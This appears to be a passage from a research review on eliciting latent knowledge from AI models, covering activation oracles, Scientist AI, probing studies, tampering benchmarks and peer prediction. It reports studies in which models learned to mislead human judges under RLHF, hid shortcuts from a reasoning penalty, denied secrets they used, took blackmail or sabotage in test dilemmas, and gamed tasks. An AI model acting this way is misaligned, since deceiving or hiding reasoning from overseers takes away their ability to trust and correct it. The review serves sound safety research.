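An oracle's training still depends on researchers knowing what it should say. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mostly avoid this requirement. They use two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the original activation is h and the rebuilt one is ĥ, the first model's reward is

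−‖h − ĥ‖²

The activation is an observable that the developers can check exactly. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions have helped researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigate several puzzles. For example, one version of Claude sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the foreign language before anything in the text suggested it, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

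But a description can be good for rebuilding an activation without being true. Both models first learn from another model's summaries of text, and *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much those summaries matter. The experimenters trained one pair of models on ordinary summaries and another on summaries meant to be false. After full training, the first pair accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations and the second for 68%. The experimenters judged 7.6% of the first pair's claims about the text plausible, but only 0.7% of the second's.

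One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. A pair trained only on the part of the summary about the end of the text accounted for 67% of the variation, so most of the other claims may add little. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and fewer documents than Anthropic's. For Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures of 64% for claims about the general theme and 24% for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several words and check important claims with other methods.

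Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools of this kind. His team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

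### Does the human simulator come back?

A tool that reads a model's activations can fail in the same way as the reporter in the vault example. The activations contain information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer as someone who had read it would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a serious difficulty in evaluating oracles. In the vault example, the oracle could reconstruct the footage and report that the diamond is there. This would be the best strategy if people wrote the oracle's training answers after watching the footage.

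Tests using facts that a model learned in training but that don't appear in its prompt provide some evidence against this, because an oracle can't find those facts by reconstructing the prompt. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models the tastes and nationalities of 100 invented people, then gave the oracles activations from prompts containing only a name. The oracles for three open-weight models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open-weight models themselves could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may be hard to read from their activations.

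A planted secret is still a fact that the researchers know and can put into words. Recovering one shows that an oracle does more than reconstruct the text, but it doesn't show that the oracle can report a kind of tampering that no person has thought of, or that training on one model's simple secrets carries over to reporting what another model has learned by itself.

Causal interventions can provide evidence about what a signal inside the model represents, even when nobody knows whether the diamond was stolen. Suppose the vault's predictor also forecasts whether a jeweler will be offered the diamond next week. Developers find a signal that seems to represent the diamond's location and change it from "there" to "gone". If the signal does represent the location, the forecast about the jeweler should change. If it represents only what the camera shows, the predicted footage should change but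 the forecast about the jeweler should stay the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6. When the system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, the model usually gave an even number to users who asked for an odd one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the written description of one activation and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and used the difference between the two to alter the model's computation. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. An earlier experiment had changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but that edit contained the word "mouse" and might only have made the word more likely. The edit about rewards contained no odd numbers, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model used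 to choose its answer.

This kind of test has limits too. The rhyme edit worked only about half the time, and a successful edit supports only what the description says about the part of the model that the researchers changed. If the thief has left a perfect fake that affects no forecast people can interpret, changing the signal for the real diamond may have no effect they can recognize.

Researchers can also change a situation in ways that should alter a model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to see whether descriptions could reveal that Claude suspected it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This held even when Claude said almost nothing about being tested. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.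 These results are good evidence that the readings vary with something relevant, but a tool that measured how artificial a text looked might show much the same pattern.

Some tools avoid training on answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, extend one such tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens calculates how small changes in a model's activations affect its later computation, and uses the result to read out concepts. It isn't trained on labels, so it can't learn from them to imitate an evaluator. But the model also represents what people would conclude, so someone still has to determine whether "diamond" in a readout refers to the object, the picture or the guards' opinion.

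### Separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true"

Researchers use reading tools to look for hidden facts inside a model trained for another purpose. Bengio and his colleagues instead propose training a predictor to answer questions about hidden facts directly. The predictor is part of a design called Scientist AI, which they introduced in 2025 and formalised in 2026. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's aim as understanding the world without having preferences about what happens in it.

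Ordinary language models learn from text in which truths, mistakes and lies all appear in the same form. Scientist AI would first convert its training data into statements that are true as recorded. A measurement, a proof or the output of a program becomes a statement of fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim, with its source and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page that says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset records that the society said so, and the predictor assigns a probability to a separate, hidden variable for whether the Earth really accelerates upward. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design, explains that all contested claims enter the data this way.

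During training, a second component, the Explainer, generates hidden statements that might account for each record. Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and training adjusts the estimates so that together they explain the data. A single hidden fact can explain many records, such as an instrument reading, a news report and a denial.

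Suppose a vault guard writes that the diamond is there, but a scale under the pedestal shows no weight. The predictor starts with a 90% probability that the diamond is there and has learned how often each record occurs when the diamond is there and when it is missing.

| | Diamond there | Diamond gone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the guard writes "there" | 0.99 | 0.60 |
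| Chance that the scale shows no weight | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Product of the three | 0.018 | 0.057 |

The probability that the diamond is there is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.057), or about 24%. If the guard's entries depend only on whether the diamond is there, the probability that he will write "there" in his next entry is 0.24 × 0.99 + 0.76 × 0.60, or about 69%. The predictor can therefore give either probability, and a person who wants to know about the diamond asks for the first. A human simulator, asked for the probability that the diamond is there, would give an answer closer to 69%.

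The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting probabilities (the prior) and the data. If P₀ is the prior and D the dataset, the right answer to a question about y given x is

P₀(y | x, D)

Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it approximates this number and nothing else influences it. Training must not reward a prediction for pleasing users or for its effects on the world. An honest answer can still be wrong because of poor data, but the predictor has no separate policy about what to report.

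They are especially concerned about confident errors, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that such errors become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for the questions people ask. Bengio makes a simpler version of the claim in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, saying that the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

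### What the data and the prior leave open

Hidden variables are only as well determined as the data and the prior make them. Let A and B be two theories of how the vault works. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

Suppose that the diamond is safe under A but has been stolen and replaced with a perfect fake under B, and that both give every possible record the same probability. The last ratio is then 1, so no amount of data changes the predictor's relative confidence in A and B. If its prior favors A by nine to one, its posterior will too. Its answer would be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but it would reflect the prior rather than any evidence about whether the diamond is safe.

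They accept that the posterior may miss a real hazard, and their safety theorem does not cover harm caused by missing data. They also require the data to become as informative about the world's causal structure as observations can be. That would help with a theft that leaves traces somewhere, but it can't settle facts that leave no observable trace.

The meaning of the hidden variables is also uncertain. The variable named "the diamond is there" might come to represent whether a well-informed person would conclude that the diamond is there. It would then give the human simulator's answer, despite its factual label. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words appear in measurements, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and claims from many sources. A variable with the wrong meaning would have to fit all of these, and they expect it to explain the data less simply than the fact would.

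This reply is plausible where people make mistakes that instruments record. If guards often wrote that the diamond was safe when the scale showed it was gone, then "what guards conclude" would explain the scale's readings poorly. The reply is weaker for mistakes that no instrument in the data reveals, because both meanings then fit the records equally well and the prior has to favor the right one. Christiano and colleagues doubted that a preference for simplicity would favor the right meaning. Bengio and colleagues treat the prior favoring it as an assumption that developers should test, for example by checking whether the predictor distinguishes a claim from its truth in subjects where it has seen few direct measurements.

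Nobody has yet tested the complete design. The 2026 paper specifies what the data conversion must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Converting a report into "someone said X" is fairly easy, but deciding which instruments to trust as direct observations is not. If the vault's footage were recorded as the fact "the diamond is on its pedestal", the predictor would learn the evaluator's mistake as an observation. It would be safer to record only that the camera produced an image of a diamond.

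Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer must state its reasoning in words, and training penalizes explanations with mutually inconsistent probabilities. But the network may still contain knowledge that never appears in these explanations, either because the system's language can't express it or because the Explainer doesn't generate the right statement. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety guarantee doesn't depend on extracting all of this knowledge. However, an owner who wants to know about one diamond needs more than that guarantee and might still have to examine the predictor's activations.

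## Which reporter training produces in practice

Theory shows that training can produce a human simulator, but not how often it will. Experiments suggest that simple methods recover most of what a model knows when no other signal in the model is as easy to find as the truth. They do worse when something else stands out more, such as whether a person in the prompt agrees with an answer. Training that rewards human approval can also make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

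### Four kinds of false answer

If a model reports that the stolen diamond is still on its pedestal, researchers can check whether the model makes errors mainly where its evaluators would, and whether it uses information about the theft in other tasks. For example, a model that has latent knowledge of the theft might forecast that someone will soon offer the diamond to a jeweler.

| | Uses the correct fact elsewhere | Doesn't use it anywhere |
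|---|---|---|
| **Errors match the evaluators' errors** | Copies their errors but knows better, as a human simulator does | Has learned their mistaken belief |
| **Errors don't match the evaluators' errors** | Conceals the fact for some other reason | Is ignorant |

No reporter can extract a fact that the model lacks, so a study that counts ignorance as dishonesty overstates the problem. Ignorance is also hard to prove, because researchers may have looked for the fact in the wrong place.

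### Training on easy questions

Optimists expect training on easy questions to teach a model to report what it already knows. A language model learns many facts from text before anyone grades its answers, and reporting them may be simpler than imitating evaluators. The same rule, to say what is true, applies to every subject, while imitating evaluators requires learning the different mistakes they make in each one, such as medicine or code.

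Some experiments support the optimists. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites two results from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could even beat training on all tasks.

Kordi and colleagues got less encouraging results. They used results from thousands of models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question is, then divided each benchmark into ten difficulty levels. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time. When the largest model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, it did well on the neighboring levels, but its performance dropped quickly from the middle levels up. Training generally helped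 less as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew, and when the gap was wide, some models did worse than before training.

All of these models trained on the benchmarks' own answer keys, so they had no fallible evaluator to imitate. Their failures are better evidence of missing skill than of dishonesty. The vault also involves a different gap, between questions people can check and questions they can't, and the model may find both easy. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models has little to do with difficulty for people. The strongest correlation with any human measure was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems, and many were close to zero or negative.

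Other recent studies find that the choice of training questions matters. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to spot violations of easily checked coding rules, then tested them on harder rules. Ordinary fine-tuning made a 4-billion-parameter model worse and a 3-billion-parameter model slightly better, so *MetaLint* relied on a further stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, to transfer the skill to the harder rules. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that models trained only on grade-school word problems, or only on extremely hard mathematics, generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

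Models have also become good at some tasks that have no answer key, such as writing. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that people can judge writing reliably, so this success is weak evidence about tasks where human judgement fails.

### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers on cue, to study errors that are not due to ignorance. They trained a separate copy of each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, making 96 in all. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital.

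The researchers then trained probes to read the answer from the models' activations, using the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. On those questions the truth and the models' output match, so a probe could learn to track either one. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the truth and the output often differ.

The AUROC measures how often a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the difference. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

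Results also depended on which layer of the network the probe read. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, even when the model was about to say something else, while some probes on later layers tracked the model's upcoming answer. Training on the same correct labels could therefore produce something like a direct reporter or something like a simulator of Bob. Probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models.

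The models copied Bob's errors but still computed the correct answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the correct answers to Bob's questions, it recovered 98% of the difference. But their design made this likely, because each model learned Alice's correct answers in the same run, so training favored computing them. Training only on Bob's answers would have favored this less, and the model might have come to represent his errors as true.

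### Tampering with the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber then run lines of code that may remove the diamond, add decoys or rewrite the vault's functions. Finally, the program measures the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault's contents. In one example, the protector rewrites two functions so that they always report a diamond's shine and name, and the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. All three measurements then indicate a diamond.

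The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple steps that can't fake the measurements, and 20,000 others. In 10% of the others, every measurement was positive but the diamond was gone. The researchers knew which programs these were but withheld this from the methods they were testing. Each method had to learn from the measurements how to distinguish real successes from faked ones.

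Training only on the trusted programs is the vault owners' original plan of using easy questions. Four other methods did better on the diamond programs, though Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close they came to the performance of a probe trained on the true answers. One of the four uses programs whose measurements disagree with each other. Disagreement suggests that an attempt at tampering failed, so a probe that learns to recognize these programs may also recognize successful attempts.

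The researchers built three more datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. Some probes trained on the easy, trusted stories scored faked successes above real ones more than half the time. A probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to tell them apart. In another dataset, where the task was to say whether a function was correct given its test results, even probes trained on the true answers did poorly, so the models' activations may not have contained the answer.

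These benchmarks closely resemble the choice between a direct reporter and a human simulator, because a detector can track either the diamond or the measurements. They don't measure how often models tamper, because the researchers put the tampering into the data themselves and no model learned to tamper for a reward.

### When another signal stands out more

Newer tests make the competing signal more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added a statement to each prompt that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. They then tried to identify the correct solution using methods that rely on labeled easy questions, methods that use no labels, and combinations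 of the two.

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the character's opinion. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The same methods did better on the unaltered problems, so a lack of mathematical knowledge doesn't explain the loss. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement stands out more in the model than punctuation or tense does.

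They also used statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for its accuracy and its political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. This may be partly because a model of this size doesn't know whether obscure political claims are true. The methods' confidence wouldn't reveal this, since in another test it was about as high for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for mathematics.

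One result supports the optimists. The researchers trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones without training it on any labeled commands. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

People's beliefs about the vault could also stand out more than the truth, and Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the signals that might do so. But the prompts in their mathematics test stated the character's opinion explicitly, while a human simulator has to work out what people would believe. The team also tested only prompts and probes, and training that changes the whole model might favor a different signal.

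### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also studied concealment. They trained three families of models to act on a fact but deny knowing it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on similar models. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The model was not ignorant of the fact, since it used it, and it was not copying anyone's mistake.

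Here too, getting the model to continue a given opening was the best method that didn't read activations, and it also beat the methods that did. Earlier, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) recovered a secret word both by questioning a model and by reading its activations. These tests show that trained denial can be quite shallow. They can't show how often denial arises without such training, because the researchers trained the models to deny.

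### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. They didn't try to make the models mislead anyone. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They tried two rewards for it, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one based on public votes for chatbots' replies. Another model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code.

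The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each. The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved of their answers more often.

| | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
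| Passages, reward from chatbot votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model made up more convincing evidence about the passages and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the judges wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't making less effort.

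Wen and colleagues also asked the judges how confident they were, but the payment scheme rewarded exaggeration. A correct verdict on a program earned $9 if the judge claimed to be certain and $4 if she claimed 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 or $2 respectively, and "unsure" always earned $2. A judge with no idea would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule and that readers shouldn't treat the answers as probabilities. The percentages in the table are less affected, because judges still earned more on average by giving the verdict that seemed more likely.

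When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem. Training on that reward therefore taught the models to exploit evaluators' errors, but it isn't clear whether the models knew their answers were wrong. The researchers tried a kind of probe that had detected deliberately planted bad code in another model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but on their own programming model it did little better than guessing. The model may have hidden its knowledge from the probe, stored it in a form the probe couldn't detect, or not known that the programs were faulty.

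One could test this by showing the trained model its own faulty programs as somebody else's work and rewarding it for finding the faults. If it found most of the faults that the judges had missed, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation. If it missed the same ones, it might just have learned a style that people find convincing.

More recent work suggests that such a style could be part of a general tendency to claim more than the model knows. The experiments in *why do models task game*, mostly on DeepSeek v4 Pro, include long coding jobs that tempt a model to game the task and simple questions about software that doesn't exist. A general tendency to overclaim would make problems on both kinds of task more common in the same models. A model with this tendency might never have checked its work, in which case it would not be hiding the truth about it.

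### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally found something closer to concealment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts much less, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

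According to the passage from Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. An evaluator who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Unmentioned ones would have risen from 112 to about 459, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801.

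Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. There, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini as people use it.

The model had no mistaken evaluator to copy. It also probably knew it was taking shortcuts, since it had openly described most of them at the start. But it could have stopped mentioning them without intending to hide them, because the penalty makes such sentences less likely whatever their purpose. Researchers could ask the model after each task whether it had taken a shortcut. If it admitted the unmentioned ones, the penalty would have changed only what it wrote while working. If it denied them but its activations still distinguished shortcuts from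 honest solutions, the case for concealment would be much stronger.

### Training that carries over

Anthropic's work on Claude gives optimists some evidence that training can change behavior well beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

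An even more distant kind of training used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. It matched the best results of training on similar dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also behaved better in a separate, broader audit. Direct training on cases like the test improved the test score so much that a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but it did not improve the results on held-out audits.

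This study measured conduct, so it can't distinguish copied errors, concealment and ignorance in a model's reports. It is still relevant because the results differed even though the AI behaved well in all the training examples. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents describing one of two sets of values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. Each model then expressed the values from its own documents in unrelated areas such as art and transportation.

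Both experiments fit the argument that correct answers alone don't determine what a model learns, and both show that developers can influence what it learns through other training. Whether such training can also make a model honest about hidden facts is a separate question. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues could train a model on documents about honest reporting, then ask it about facts that it uses correctly elsewhere but that well-informed people get wrong.

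### Measuring how often it happens

An experiment could measure the rate directly by combining parts of these designs. Researchers would need a model that accurately forecasts the consequences of a hidden event, and a record of the mistakes people make about that event. They would train a reporter only on cases that people judge correctly, then test it on cases that people misjudge. A direct reporter would answer correctly, a human simulator would repeat the recorded mistakes, and an ignorant reporter would also make other mistakes.

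Researchers would also have to repeat the training many times, because the result can depend on chance, as it did in the arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues. If 20 independent runs all produced direct reporters, the true rate of human simulators could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 runs without a human simulator, and the result would apply only to the kind of model, training and hidden fact tested.

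## Whether agreement among AI models indicates truth

Peer-prediction scores reward a model when its answers help predict other models' answers. They can bring out a hidden fact only if the models' answers agree because the models know that fact. But the models are also all good at judging how things will look to people, and their answers could agree for that reason.

### Two signals and one answer

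In a hypothetical example, two models answer yes-or-no questions about whether a diamond is in its vault. The diamond is there in half of the cases. People watching the footage would also conclude that it is there in half of the cases, but their conclusion is unrelated to whether it is, as might happen in a set of robberies that fool the camera. Each model is right 80% of the time about whether the diamond is there and 99% of the time about what people would conclude, and the two models err independently.

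If both models report the hidden fact, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both report appearances, they agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98. With even odds, the mutual information between their answers depends only on the agreement rate a. In bits, it is

1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

| | Both report the hidden fact | Both report appearances | One reports each |
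|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same question | 68% | 98% | 50% |
| Agreement above chance | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Average payment under the determinant mechanism | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0 |

Reporting the hidden fact is an equilibrium, because a model that switched alone would earn nothing. Reporting appearances is also an equilibrium, and every score in the table rewards it much more.

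In the earlier example with several copies of the vault AI, every copy knew exactly where the diamond was, so honest copies scored almost as well as human simulators. Here the models know the hidden fact only imperfectly, so honest models score much worse than human simulators. They would score equally well only if they could determine the hidden fact as reliably as they determine how things appear.

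### Why the theorems allow this

The theorems about peer prediction compare only different ways of reporting one given signal, which Qiu and colleagues call a participant's "personal answer". They therefore don't rule out a higher-scoring equilibrium in which models report appearances.

The theorems do apply if we treat everything a model has observed as its signal. If two models each report both the hidden fact and the appearances, their reports share 0.10 + 0.86 = 0.96 bits, more than if they reported only one of the two. But a yes-or-no answer can't convey both, and a model scores higher by reporting the appearances than the hidden fact.

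Gao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every mechanism that works without knowledge of how the signals are distributed and without access to true answers. Suppose that, under some mechanism, honest reports of signal A pay everyone at least as much as honest reports of signal B. If the evaluator wants B but respondents can also observe A, they gain nothing by reporting B instead. Payments depend only on the reports, not on which signal the evaluator wanted. The problem is worse if B takes more effort to observe than A, as reading an essay takes more effort than glancing at its length.

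Forcing a yes-or-no answer causes problems even when there is only one kind of signal. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who form an impression of an essay's quality on a continuous scale but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose the average impression is 0, the teacher asks graders to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1, and graders earn a reward for agreeing. A grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that a peer's impression is above 0.1, so she reports "low". This raises the effective threshold, which gives graders just above it the same reason to switch, until everyone reports "low". More sophisticated mechanisms can prevent this collapse, but often only one threshold is stable, and the teacher can't choose it.

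Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer-grained reports and converting them into a yes or no afterwards. Similarly, the vault's owners could ask each model where the diamond is and what people would conclude. In the illustration, honest answers to both questions earn 0.96 bits, while answering both with what people would conclude earns 0.86. However, the models could earn more by using the first answer to report an irrelevant feature that they all read perfectly, such as the first letter of the question.

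Checking a few answers against the truth would let the evaluator reward the signal it wants, but Gao and colleagues found that adding peer scores to such checks can do harm. Suppose the evaluator checks some answers and scores the rest against a peer's, rewarding agreement above chance in both cases. A checked answer scores 0.30 on average if it reports the hidden fact and 0 if it reports appearances. When its peers report appearances, a model gains by switching to the hidden fact only if the evaluator checks more than 62% of answers. If unchecked answers instead received a fixed score, the model would gain by switching however small the share of answers checked.

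### Polling five models

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan et al., 2026) tested whether combining many answers makes the result more truthful. Five open-weight models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, each answered every question 25 times, for 125 votes per question. The yes-or-no questions came from four sets: general facts, common sense, very hard expert questions, and forecasts of events after the models' training.

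The researchers tried five voting rules: a simple majority, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" rule. This last rule is closely related to Bayesian truth serum and picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% to agree. The other 20% answer "no" and expect 80% to answer "yes". On average, people predict that 92% will answer "yes", but only 80% do, so the rule correctly picks "no". The rule works because some respondents know the answer and foresee the majority's mistake.

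No rule for combining answers consistently beat a single answer. On general facts, a majority vote over one 20-billion-parameter model's answers raised its accuracy from 74% to 80%, but voting did not improve the largest model's accuracy. On the forecasts, every rule did about as well as guessing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard this as the clearest negative result, but the models' single answers were also right only about half the time, so the models may have had no useful information about the future for a vote to recover.

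Some of the reported drop in accuracy from voting is also hard to interpret. On the common-sense questions, the 20-billion-parameter model was right in 62.5% of its single answers, but its majority answer was right on only 38.9% of questions. For both figures to hold, the votes must have been fairly close on many of the questions it got wrong. When votes are close, the winning answer should often change with the sampling, yet a different sampling temperature changed the most common answer in only 1.5% of cases on this set. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the answers were processed.

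On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, but on the other sets it did no better than chance. The expert set had only 35 questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of questions that leading models had failed. The five models' single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When questions are selected because models get them wrong, many signals based on the models' answers will point to the wrong answer. The result is still a warning about hidden facts, because models are also especially likely to share mistakes about them.

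In the most revealing test, the researchers had models choose A, B, C or D for each of 10,000 strings of random characters, so there were no right answers. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so the models must have responded to the same features of the strings. A mutual-information score would reward this agreement, even though it carries no information that an evaluator wants.

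Models in the study were also better at predicting other models' votes than at judging whether their own answers were correct. A human simulator would need a similar skill, but it would have to predict people rather than other models.

### How much of the agreement is error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to measure how often they make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

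Random picking is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answers. This correction helps show whether two models are unusually alike, but it matters less for peer prediction, which rewards a shared wrong answer whether it comes from the models' similarity or from the question itself.

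A common summary is the number of effective votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges one adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to choices between pairs of answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) to labels for online shopping.

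| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

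When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. But the study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. It therefore measured how often models depart from human judgement in the same way, and a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, would have scored perfectly.

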